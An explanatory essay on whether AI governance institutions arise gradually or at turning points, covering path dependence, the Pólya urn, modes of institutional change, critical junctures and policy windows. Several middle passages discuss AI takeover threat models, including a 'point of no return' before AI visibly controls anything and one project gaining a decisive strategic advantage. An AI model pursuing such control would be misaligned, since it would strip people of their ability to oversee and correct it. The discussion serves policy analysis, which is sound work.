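# Whether AI Governance Institutions Emerge Gradually or at a Turning Point

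## What it means for governance to emerge gradually or at a turning point

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, agencies and habits that shapes how people, firms and states build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it does not exist yet, and people who study it disagree about how the lasting parts will arrive. Some expect them to develop gradually. A standards body might publish a method for testing AI models, insurers might start to ask for the test, a legislature might make audits compulsory, and an agency might hire inspectors. After fifteen years, there would be an extensive set of rules that nobody had designed as a whole and that would be hard to remove. Others think most of that activity will have little lasting effect. They expect the lasting rules to come either in the few months after a disaster, when governments pass what they had refused to pass for a decade, or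 when one company or country gets so far ahead in AI that it can set terms for everybody else.

These two people could agree on every fact about current AI laws and still disagree about which events will matter in thirty years.

The disagreement is older than AI, and both views appear in *Institutions*, an essay by an economic historian (North, 1991). North wrote that institutions "evolve incrementally", so each stage makes sense only as part of a sequence. He also linked secure property rights in England to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which put Parliament above the crown and which he described as a fundamental restructuring of the state.

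### Institutions and power structures

An institution is a lasting set of rules, offices or practices that shapes what people, firms or states do, such as Britain's traffic rules, with their convention of driving on the left. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, gives a similar definition and applies it to money, language and table manners as well as to law. Two of his points bear on when an institution begins. First, an institution persists while nobody is using it, as the British monarchy does when the whole royal family is asleep. Second, a widely ignored law becomes a rule in Hodgson's sense only once enforcement has made compliance customary. An AI law may therefore become an institution years after a parliament passes it, and whether the change seems sudden can depend on which of the two dates is used.

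*Formal and informal institutions* points out that informal institutions such as custom sometimes change rapidly, as written law can, and that in some cases they do so because the state has legislated.

A governance institution makes, applies or enforces rules for others, as a food safety agency does when its inspectors close a dirty restaurant. The category is looser between countries. Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* includes informal clubs such as the G7, small secretariats that help carry out a treaty, and organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) found no single body in charge of AI and described a "regime complex", meaning several partly overlapping arrangements with no clear centre or hierarchy.

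A power structure is the distribution of the ability to make and enforce decisions, whether or not it is written into any rule. In a family firm, for example, a retired founder may hold no post, yet nobody signs a large contract without calling her first. Similarly, if three companies owned nearly all the computers capable of training advanced AI, they would have a say over AI policy that no statute gave them. Power can therefore shift substantially without any change in the law, and someone who watches only for new laws would miss the shift.

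### Consolidation and feedback

Consolidation is the process by which an arrangement becomes hard to reverse. Suppose a club moves its weekly meeting to Tuesday for a month. Members rearrange their childcare and sign up for Wednesday classes, and by spring moving the meeting back would upset half of them, even though nobody voted to make Tuesday permanent. Hodgson describes a deeper version, in which institutions shape people's habits and even their aspirations, and those habits then sustain the institutions.

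The club's Tuesday is an example of positive feedback, a process in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely, whether or not that direction is good. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* gives the everyday example of a stock that people buy because its price is rising, which pushes the price up further. Its political example is prescription drug coverage. The more politicians talk about it, the more the public worries, which gives politicians more reason to talk about it.

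Negative feedback counteracts change. A thermostat turns up the heating when the room cools, so the temperature stays roughly constant. Much of politics works the same way. When a policy favours one interest group too much, the losers organise and pull it back. An AI governance regime under strong negative feedback would develop neither gradually nor suddenly, because every new rule would provoke enough lobbying to cancel it.

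The presence of positive feedback alone can't decide between the two observers above, because both of their accounts depend on it, although Baumgartner and Jones connect it mainly with dramatic change. In the gradualist's account, it runs slowly, because auditors, once hired, lobby for more auditing. In the turning-point account, it runs fast, as in a panic or a bandwagon, and then stops, so that whatever is in place at that point can become entrenched.

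### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Many turning-point arguments concern AI more capable than any people have governed before. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast.

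Researchers have not settled on one definition of AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, leaving out physical skill and economic value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as one family of definitions among several, and notes that even this fairly precise version leaves open whether a system must act on its own or may wait for prompts. Predictions that power will shift "when AGI arrives" are therefore ambiguous, because the arrival date depends on the definition.

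A narrower threshold may be more relevant to an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as AI that can do the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, and so produce markedly better successors. They list it separately from AGI because some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI and others after it.

### Three questions that people run together

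"Will it be gradual?" can mean at least three things, each of which needs its own answer: how fast AI capabilities rise, how fast institutions change, and when the outcome becomes hard to reverse.

When applied to AI capabilities, the word "gradual" is misleading by itself because people take it to mean "slow". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The forecast has no sudden jump, but the whole change fits within a single US presidential term.

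Institutions can develop slowly even when technology changes quickly. States agreed a convention on road traffic in 1968 and amended it to deal with autonomous vehicles only in 2015, according to Tallberg and colleagues. At the time of their survey, talks on autonomous weapons had produced only a preliminary working definition of the weapons under discussion, although the technology had moved quickly. Even bodies that seem to have been created all at once can follow years of earlier work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which many proposals for an AI body copy, came after almost two decades of international scientific assessments, according to a critic cited by the Institute for Law & AI.

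Governance can also change suddenly when the technology has barely changed. Cigarettes worked much the same way in the 1990s as they had forty years earlier, but the American tobacco settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and took its advertisements off billboards. Baumgartner and Jones cite the settlement and the creation of Medicare in 1965 as cases that standard operating procedures cannot explain. No burst of invention set the timing of either. The sudden national tobacco settlement did, however, come out of a chain of local decisions. Most of the action began with legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied.

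Reversibility is the hardest of the three to observe, because the ability to change course can be lost before the outcome is visible. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo argues that planning for AI catastrophe should focus on the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before AI systems visibly control anything. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* adds that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world economic growth noticeably speeds up, though it acknowledges that the arguments for this are not conclusive.

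Kokotajlo's concern is narrower than consolidation in general, since harmless or even excellent arrangements can also become hard to reverse. But with consolidation too, the visible event and the decisive one can happen at different times. A treaty might ratify a balance of power that had been firm for years, or a famous law might stay easy to repeal for a decade. Kokotajlo also allows that the "point" may be a period of several years in which influence is gradually lost, and that this period may already have begun. If so, the outcome could become irreversible without any turning point.

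### A crisis that makes rules, and a lead that gives control

People who expect a turning point are also not all expecting the same thing.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that a serious AI crisis could weaken vetoes and make inaction worse for states until they agree to rules they now refuse. Political scientists would call such a period a critical juncture, a relatively short time in which choices are unusually likely to determine a lasting outcome. Many actors take part, and they leave behind institutions, such as a treaty or an agency with new powers.

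The other expectation is that one actor gains control through a lead in capability. *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a technological and general lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. A de facto world government is only one of several possibilities the paper lists. Another is that "not much" happens: progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope.

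A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the other. A crisis can produce rules while AI is advancing slowly. A capability lead can arise without a disaster, and it could settle who holds power without producing any new law. The claims also call for different evidence. How governments responded to nuclear accidents or bank failures is relevant to the claim about crises, but it is very little help in judging whether a company could outgrow its government. The two could also conflict, if an early scare led governments to break up a lead before it became decisive.

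Fast AI progress also does not by itself put one actor in control. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single group could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if the transition to advanced AI took several years. He reasoned that a technological lead of about thirty years was plausibly enough to dominate rivals during the industrial era, so if progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he kept this reasoning but withdrew his further claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead.

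The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader is G ideas ahead and its rivals gain r ideas a year, its lead in time is G/r years. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead shrinks to under four months unless G has also grown tenfold. G can grow fast enough to hold the lead steady when every project keeps its discoveries secret, but the lead in time shrinks greatly when nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public work that its rivals can also read. Kokotajlo came to think that widely spread progress makes it harder for any one actor to gain control, though he guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start might still manage it. So the claim about a capability lead depends on how concentrated research is as well as how fast it moves.

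### Building now or preparing for an opening

Whether governance emerges gradually or at a turning point affects where to put limited effort. If it emerges gradually, the later regime will grow out of modest institutions founded now, so their design deserves care even when their powers are small. Stix (2021) makes this case in *Foundations for the Future*, arguing that new institutions are difficult to change once they exist and that early ones will either constrain or catalyse what governments can do later. If the lasting rules will instead come out of a brief opening, it makes more sense to prepare for it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend ready-made treaty texts, AI safety institutes with a formal role in a crisis, and diplomatic back-channels.

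The two programmes overlap. Stix observes that in moments of unexpected change, governments often turn to existing institutions and legal texts because it is quicker. Chatham House, on the other side, agrees that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. Still, a negotiator with one year will probably have to choose between getting a weak auditing standard into force and drafting a strong treaty that no government will sign today.

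Preparing for a capability lead requires different work. A treaty drafted in advance for use after a disaster would do little to constrain a project that was already too strong to bind. On this view, the urgent task is to settle who controls the leading project, and on what terms, while outsiders still have some influence over it.

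## How institutions grow step by step

Taking care over small early institutions makes sense only if early steps matter more than later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explained why they often do. He starts from economics, where a process has increasing returns if each step along a path makes staying on it more rewarding than switching to an alternative. Leaving then becomes harder the longer people wait. Increasing returns are a form of positive feedback, and the main task in studying them is to find their sources.

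### Why politics is prone to increasing returns

Pierson took four sources of self-reinforcement from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who had studied how one technology drives out another that may be just as good. The first is set-up costs. Founding an agency takes a staff, a building and a political fight, so keeping an existing agency for another year is easier than founding a new one. The second is learning, since inspectors get better at inspecting and firms get better at filling in the forms. The third is coordination, which matters when a choice becomes more useful as more people make it. For example, companies build petrol stations where people drive, which leads more people to buy cars. The fourth is that people adapt their expectations. Someone deciding whether to give her evenings to a new political party will want to know whether thousands of others will do the same, and if everybody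 expects the party to fail, it probably will.

North had already argued that all four apply to institutions, and most strongly to systems of institutions that fit together. In his example, if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

Pierson argues that these effects are more common in politics than people assume, and often harder to reverse than in markets. A worker who dislikes her boss can look for another job, but a citizen who dislikes a law can't switch to another legislature. Firms can also tell fairly quickly from prices and profits that they are failing, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a ministry works, so bad arrangements survive. Politicians also have little reason to fix problems that will arise after they leave office. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, refused an adviser's request to deal with the long-term financing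 of Social Security because he saw a shortfall due in 2010 as "some other guy's problem". Some of the rigidity is deliberate. Officials who expect their rivals to take over soon may design an agency that nobody, including themselves, can easily redirect.

Power is a source of feedback missing from Arthur's list. People with authority can use it to rewrite the rules and gain more. A party that wins narrowly might redraw the electoral districts, win the next election comfortably, and use its larger majority to change who may vote. Pierson argues that small differences in resources can grow into large ones this way, and that the conflict becomes harder to see as the gap widens. The weaker side stops contesting decisions it expects to lose, and may eventually stop thinking of them as contestable. Open disputes would then be rarest where the imbalance was largest.

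Pierson's evidence is suggestive. He cites Theda Skocpol's research on 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding, though the other 30 eventually fell below it. Many of these groups lasted a long time, but their persistence doesn't measure feedback, since a group might also last because people keep wanting what it offers.

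The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that increasing returns often trap people in a bad choice. If an option is better in the long run, they argued, investors will bear its early losses to collect the later profits. Pierson accepts that this argument partly holds for products. But nobody can patent a basic economic institution or raise venture capital for one, and a politician up for re-election in two years gains little from benefits that take a decade to arrive.

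Pierson acknowledges that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain's did with the metric system. Switching was fairly easy for each person there, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to do it together, which a government can order. He expects such changes to be rare where switching is hard for each person.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of increasing returns that lets us calculate exactly how much early steps matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another ball of the same colour.

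The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4. A blue instead would bring it back to 1/2, but with four balls in the urn, the next draw would change the chance less than the first draw did.

After many draws the share of red balls settles down, but at the start every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures how uncertain the final share still is. With r red and b blue balls in the urn, the variance of the final red share is rb/((r + b)²(r + b + 1)). At the start this is 1/12, or about 0.083. Drawing a red ball first reduces it by a third, to 2/(9 × 4) = 1/18, or about 0.056.

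If the first ten draws split evenly, five of each colour, the urn holds six red balls and six blue, and the best guess for the final share is still one half. But the variance has fallen to 36/(144 × 13) = 1/52, or about 0.019, less than a quarter of its starting value. Any uneven split would have reduced it further. Each new draw also has less influence. The first red draw moves the expected final share from 50% to about 67%. A red on the eleventh draw, after an even ten, moves it from 50% to about 54%, and a red after a hundred evenly split draws moves it by about half a percentage point.

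The urn receives no shock at any stage. Every draw follows the same rule, but the first few largely determine the outcome. A gradual process can therefore have a decisive early period that looks exactly like the rest of it.

The urn model is an imperfect picture of politics. Drawing red then blue leaves the urn in the same state as drawing blue then red, so early draws matter only because the urn is nearly empty when they happen. In politics, the order itself can matter. A union that has organised 40% of its potential members is in a different position if it used to have 100% than if it used to have 10%, to adapt an example Pierson takes from the sociologist Andrew Abbott. The urn also usually settles on a mixture of colours, whereas Pierson suspects that many social processes are closer to a choice between two end states.

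In the urn model of path dependence, the losing colour never disappears. *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development* uses this feature to argue against writers who treat path dependence as deterministic. Alternatives remain available, and people can choose to return to an old or redundant way of doing things when they see a need for change.

### What should count as path dependence

Loosely defined, path dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. That describes nearly everything in history, so Pierson reserved the term for processes with increasing returns. In *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, Rixen and Viola (2009) wanted to narrow it further. They define a process as path dependent only if it is self-reinforcing and the reinforcement is endogenous, meaning it comes from the workings of the institution itself. Their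 2015 version, *Putting path dependence in its place*, starts from the same two attributes.

An institution can be stable without being path dependent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating in any given round, but both do better if neither cheats. If the game has no known end, two players may cooperate indefinitely, each copying the other's last move. This arrangement enforces itself, but it doesn't deepen, because the reward is the same in every round. Someone could deepen it by paying the players a bonus that grew with each successful round, but that reinforcement would come from outside the institution. Rixen and Viola would call an institution path dependent only if something inside it, such as learning or sunk costs, raises the returns.

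Institutions can also undermine themselves. The March of Dimes, an American charity, set out to eradicate polio, and its success threatened to leave it without a purpose. It survived by adopting a new one.

Even Pierson's list is too broad by this test. A ruling group may owe its position to money or allies unrelated to the institution it protects, in which case something external sustains the institution. North's usage meets the test even less well, because the limited rationality he relies on is a trait of people in general.

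Rixen and Viola also distinguish the pace of a change from its source, and they warn against using "path dependent" to mean "gradual". An agency might grow slowly for thirty years because a foreign donor kept paying for it. Its growth would look path dependent, but the agency could still collapse when the payments stopped. Judging whether gradual growth will last therefore requires knowing what drove it.

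A definition this strict fits few real cases, because most mix internal and outside causes. Rixen and Viola themselves suspect that most studies of path dependence bring in an outside cause at some point. The two kinds of cause can also be hard to separate, for instance when an agency's budget comes from a legislature but depends on the reputation the agency has earned.

### Four ways that rules change slowly

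Increasing returns explain how an institution becomes hard to change, but they are less useful for explaining how one changes gradually. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* uses the British House of Lords to show that small reforms can add up to a transformation. The Lords grew out of informal meetings that the Crown held with great landowners in the thirteenth century, and later became a hereditary chamber. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative government added life peers in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers around 2000. By then the chamber, once a stronghold of the aristocracy, was becoming a defender of civil liberties.

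Mahoney and Thelen observe that rules distribute resources unequally, so someone nearly always has a reason to want them changed. No rule is precise enough to cover every situation, either, and people fight over what it means and how strictly to enforce it. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change, building on Streeck and Thelen's 2005 inventory.

Layering means adding new rules while keeping the old ones. Across Europe, social democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary ones. The conservatives hope the voluntary pensions will eventually outweigh the public ones. In Brazil, health reformers worked inside the authoritarian government's institutions and built up municipal services within a centralised system. The results became visible when democracy returned, so a change that had taken years seemed to have come with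 the new regime.

Under drift, the rules stay the same while the world changes. As Japanese voters moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party neglected to reallocate parliamentary seats to match. Rural votes came to count for more, which helped the party stay in power.

Conversion is the use of existing rules for a new purpose. In 1981 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers exploited ambiguities in the laws to promote company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker. Reinterpretation can also make a law stronger. The US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 and, as a compromise, gave it very little power. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law so broadly that the United States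 ended up with one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes.

In displacement, new rules replace old ones. This happens abruptly in revolutions, but it can also happen slowly, as in China, where market institutions grew up in competition with state-controlled ones and drew people away from them.

In Mahoney and Thelen's theory, the likely mode of change depends on whether defenders of the status quo can veto change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

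| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement | Conversion |

Strong vetoes make it hard to replace a rule or openly apply it in a new way. They are much less effective against additions, and almost useless against neglect, because a veto can't force anyone to update a rule. When rules leave little room for interpretation, reformers have to add to them or replace them. When rules leave a lot of room, the same text can produce very different results. For example, some American presidents have enforced workplace safety law vigorously and others barely at all.

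By 2004, Kenya's land titles had fallen into disrepute. They show how far drift can go, and they are an awkward case for increasing returns because the system seemed to have everything that positive feedback needs. The colonial administration began documenting land rights in the early 1900s, and the government that took over at independence in 1963 embraced the system. Titles helped owners keep their land and borrow against it, so each new owner had a reason to defend the registry.

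In his chapter of Mahoney and Thelen's volume, Ato Onoma argues that the trouble started before the arrival of multiparty democracy in 1991, which many people blamed for it. Much of the fraud of the 1990s repeated what swindlers had done in the 1970s. Politicians let it happen and offered to protect people's property in return for political support. The forgeries worked only as long as people trusted the documents, and each forgery weakened that trust.

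### Explaining how institutions begin

The urn model starts with two balls and doesn't explain how they got there. Self-reinforcement, as a theory of institutions, similarly doesn't explain how institutions begin. Rixen and Viola report Thelen's complaint that path dependence is "both too contingent and too deterministic", since almost any accident can decide the outcome at the start but hardly anything can change it later. Arthur listed unpredictability first among the properties of such processes, so an observer can't use the theory to predict in a new agency's first year whether it will last.

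Founding an institution does not always start a self-reinforcing process. In *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*, Bernhard gives the example of Germany between 1918 and 1949, when regimes quickly replaced one another.

Pierson replies that the starting event does not have to be large. Claims about critical junctures depend on increasing returns to explain why a juncture's results last. But increasing returns can also give a minor event the same lasting effect if it comes early enough.

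Mahoney and Thelen go further and do not treat an institution's founding as a problem separate from its later change. The groups that fight over a rule when a government makes it keep fighting over what it means. The rule lasts only while someone keeps building support for it, and those supporters may be new. German unions opposed company-based vocational training when it began in the late nineteenth century. Later, as workers who had qualified through it filled their ranks, the unions came to want to control the system rather than abolish it. In the United States, Franklin Roosevelt tied Social Security to workers' contributions so that populists could not expand it recklessly. Decades later, the same feature protected it from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

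These replies weaken the objection without removing it. An institution can last for different reasons than the ones that created it, so a modest or even contested start is no evidence that it will stay unimportant. But the gradualists offer little help in predicting which few of the many modest starts will grow. Working backwards from the survivors also makes it easy to exaggerate how decisive their early steps were, because books rarely cover the agencies that began in the same way and then disappeared.

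### Blocking change from below

*When Do Institutions “Bite”?* (Capoccia, 2016) criticizes gradual-change theory on the grounds that if outsiders can always reinterpret a rule or build a coalition against it, it is hard to see what difference the rule makes. Capoccia accepts that slow transformation is common. He is less interested in whether a given change counts as "transformative", which can be a matter of perspective, than in when the people who run an institution can stop it from changing. He describes two ways in which they do this.

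One mechanism works through the categories that rules use to sort people and actions. When many connected laws use the same category for a long time, the public comes to see it as natural, and anyone who wants to change it has to argue against common sense. Judges and officials, who care about their reputations, will usually apply it as people expect. Researchers can measure how consistent the categories are. Lieberman and Singh, whom Capoccia cites, checked nine policy areas, including the census, marriage and education, for ethnic categories and summed the results in an index from 0 to 9.

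Capoccia's main example is German "militant democracy", the rules that let the state act against political extremists. The 1949 constitution and a 1952 court ruling separated legitimate politics from attacks on the democratic order, and the same distinction runs through the rules on parties, associations, free speech and public employment. The political vetting of civil servants caused an international controversy in the 1970s, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1975. An attempt to ban the far-right NPD, which began in 2001, failed because government spies had infiltrated the party. Enforcement was uneven and neo-Nazi activity continued. Even so, the rules had not changed in substance after more than 65 years, which counts against the idea that imperfect compliance eventually weakens a rule.

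Incumbents can also control the timing of reform. Reformers may force a subject onto the agenda, but incumbents who decide when to act on it can promise a review, wait until people lose interest, and then change very little. During the 2000s, French politicians responded to several scandals over executive pay by calling for tighter rules, but the government repeatedly passed the matter to industry committees. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, a government that wanted to weaken the protection of large shareholders negotiated with managers' associations for two years. The press had largely lost interest by the time they reached a compromise, and lobbyists kept even the compromise from becoming law.

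Gradualists point out that the losers of a political fight don't disappear. Capoccia answers that this is true almost everywhere, so it cannot explain why some institutions change and others do not.

Mahoney and Thelen's theory partly answers this objection. It already allows for strong vetoes, which push change into layering and drift without necessarily ending it, so an incumbent who keeps a rule unchanged may be letting it drift. The committees and lobbying in Capoccia's examples also fit their claim that stability takes continuous political work. Capoccia concedes that entrenched categories can give way. Women's suffrage and civil rights for ethnic minorities both overturned distinctions that many laws had shared, though only after long and difficult campaigns. His cases are illustrations, so they show that blocking can work but not how often it does.

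Waiting probably works best for incumbents when the demands for reform are sudden. A scandal can put reform on the agenda within days, but the public's attention tends to fade before the incumbents have to decide anything. Campaigners who can keep up the pressure for years are harder to outwait.

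## How a turning point can set institutions

Incumbents can outwait a scandal as long as they control the timetable and whatever supports the old arrangement remains in place. When those supports fail, for example because a government loses a war or a currency collapses, leaders can for a few months choose options that nobody would have taken seriously a year earlier. Such periods are called critical junctures, a term that many political scientists used loosely until Capoccia and Kelemen tried to define it precisely in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007).

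### What makes a juncture critical

"The Study of Critical Junctures" defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices have a "substantially heightened probability" of affecting a particular later outcome.

"Relatively short" means short compared with what follows. A ten-year period could be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. Absolute length matters too, because the longer a period of freedom lasts, the more likely old constraints are to return or new ones to form.

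During a juncture, choices must be more likely to matter than they are before or after it. This distinguishes a juncture from a tipping point, such as a roof collapsing in February after snow has built up all winter. The collapse is sudden, but the danger grew with every snowfall, and there was no short period in which the owner's choices mattered far more than usual.

More than one option must also have been open. Capoccia and Kelemen call this contingency, which does not mean randomness. Capoccia explains in *Critical Junctures* that earlier conditions limit the options but leave people real choices within those limits. One example he and Kelemen use is the historian Henry Turner's study of January 1933, the month Hitler became German chancellor. Turner thought a return to full democracy was already out of reach but a military regime was still possible. The army could have kept order, many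 officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling. About a dozen men decided the outcome, and Turner concluded from the documents that they could have chosen differently.

A juncture is critical only in relation to a particular institution. A crisis might remake a country's party system but leave its courts and pensions unchanged. The question of whether a given year was "the turning point for AI governance" is therefore too vague, since decisions made that year might have settled who inspects AI models but not who owns the computers.

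The emphasis on a few powerful people departs from the Pólya urn, where every draw follows the same rule. W. Brian Arthur imagined drivers on an island drifting towards one side of the road through many small chance events. Capoccia and Kelemen answer that in much of Europe politicians chose the side. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's armies spread it across the continent.

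### Measuring how critical a juncture was

Capoccia and Kelemen measure a juncture by its probability jump and its temporal leverage. The probability jump is how much likelier the outcome became, with extra weight if it ended up close to certain. Temporal leverage is how long the effects ran compared with the length of the juncture itself. They suggest combining the two like this:

C = (P₁ − P₀)/(1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀)

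P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability just afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a year of talks raises the chance of a permanent inspection agency from 10% to 60%, and the agency opens ten years later. The first part of the formula is 0.5/1.51, or 0.33, and the second is ln 10, or 2.30. Multiplying them gives the talks a score of about 0.76. Now suppose that six hours before the opening, an hour of frantic bargaining raises the chance from 90% to 95%. The bargaining scores 0.05/1.05 times ln 6, or about 0.09, so the talks score almost nine times as high.

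Because the score is logarithmic, ancient events do not automatically score highest. If the aftermath of the talks lasted a hundred years instead of ten, their score would only double. A juncture that lasts as long as its aftermath scores zero.

Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make explicit what historians already argue about when they disagree over which event mattered more. They don't want historians to calculate scores with it, and nobody can measure the probabilities precisely.

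Capoccia and Kelemen apply this to the European Union, which began as an organisation based on treaties and acquired something close to a federal constitution. They choose as the turning point the inclusion of Article 177 in the Treaty of Rome, which let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. This was earlier and less dramatic than the more obvious candidate, the court's rulings in 1963 and 1964 that people could rely on European law in national courts and that it overrode conflicting national law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. Cases began to flow to the court, national judges gained the court's support in their domestic battles, and litigants found a new way to win theirs. Each of these developments encouraged the others.

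The famous rulings score lower as turning points. Their doctrines did not become established across the whole Community until 1979, and a court with a steady supply of cases and an interest in its own power could well have made the same rulings a few years later.

Capoccia and Kelemen rely on other scholars' research for the size of the jump that Article 177 caused and do not test it themselves. But if they are right, a turning point can be a procedural clause that hardly anyone notices, followed by decades of gradual growth. A gradualist and a believer in turning points could then both describe the same institution correctly.

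### Junctures in which nothing changes

When several options are open, one is usually to keep things as they are. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore count near misses as junctures, and they built the formula to allow for them. For example, a democracy might have a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years. During a month-long coup attempt the chance drops to 40%, and when the coup fails it returns to 90%. P₀ is the lowest value during the juncture, so the jump is 0.5 and the score is about 2.2, even though a comparison of before and after would show no change.

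They include such cases to avoid selection bias. A researcher who studies only the crises that produced new rules will tend to overestimate how often crises produce them. In his work on interwar Europe, Capoccia compared democracies that collapsed with others that survived similar crises, which helped him identify the decisions that made the difference.

Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, define a critical juncture as a major episode of institutional innovation that leaves an enduring legacy, which excludes near misses. A treaty that fell one vote short of adoption could be a critical juncture under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition but not under Collier and Munck's. Measuring how often an opening leads to lasting rules requires Capoccia and Kelemen's broader definition, because it includes the openings that failed to produce them.

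### Loosened constraints and ready proposals

A crisis can make change possible without determining what the change will be. *What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer, 2009) builds a theory on this difference, separating permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which produce the new outcome while the constraints are loose. The outcome still needs something to reinforce it after the juncture closes.

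Suppose an AI system that many banks use fails and freezes payments in a dozen countries for a week. The banks' lobbyists lose most of their influence, and this permissive part of the turning point lets governments do things they could not do before. Whether a government then licenses AI companies, bans some uses or sets up a public payment system may depend on which ministry has already drafted a bill and which party is in office, so two countries could suffer the same failure and end up with very different rules.

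Collier and Munck likewise warn against confusing the shock with the juncture. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, were a shock, and the candidate for a juncture is the change in American law that followed. Large shocks can also leave an institution unaffected. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier studied how eight Latin American states first gave organised labour a legal place in politics, and found that even the Great Depression had not directly contributed to this change.

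The political scientist John Kingdon gave a more detailed account of how an opening becomes a law. He based it on the US federal government, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe its later spread to at least 65 countries. Kingdon rejected the tidy picture in which a politician notices a problem, officials work out the options and the politician picks the best one. He described three "streams" that run separately:

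- In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to another, often after a dramatic event.
- In the policy stream, researchers, officials and interest groups spend years revising proposals until they are workable and acceptable to the people who matter.
- In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups change what politicians are willing to do.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention moves faster than anyone can design a good policy, so the proposal usually has to exist before the window opens, and its supporters wait for a suitable problem. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who connect a solution to a problem, and they may have promoted the same solution for several different problems. Cairney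 and Zahariadis add that politicians may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know somebody has an answer.

Later researchers were less hopeful that disasters would lead to change. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reports Thomas Birkland's finding that a dramatic event doesn't automatically open a window. Whether it does depends on whether people already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. Other researchers distinguish two kinds of window. During an agenda window, a proposal, or at least a commitment to act, reaches the political agenda. A decision window is the later period when supporters have to find votes and get past vetoes. The French executive pay scandals fit this distinction well, since each one opened the agenda window but the industry committees kept the decision window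 shut.

Public attention also draws politicians to some aspects of a problem more than others. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of how attention to AI on social media affected the US Congress. Politicians' interest in AI followed the public's overall, but when Schiff separated the topics, this held for AI's economic side and not for its ethics. A policy window that opened because voters feared for their jobs might therefore do little to help pass a draft law on fairness.

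Most of this research concerns domestic politics. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’* examines the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar and argues that foreign policy windows vary in size and may be harder to exploit than the success stories suggest. This is a reason to be cautious about treaties drafted in advance for use after a disaster.

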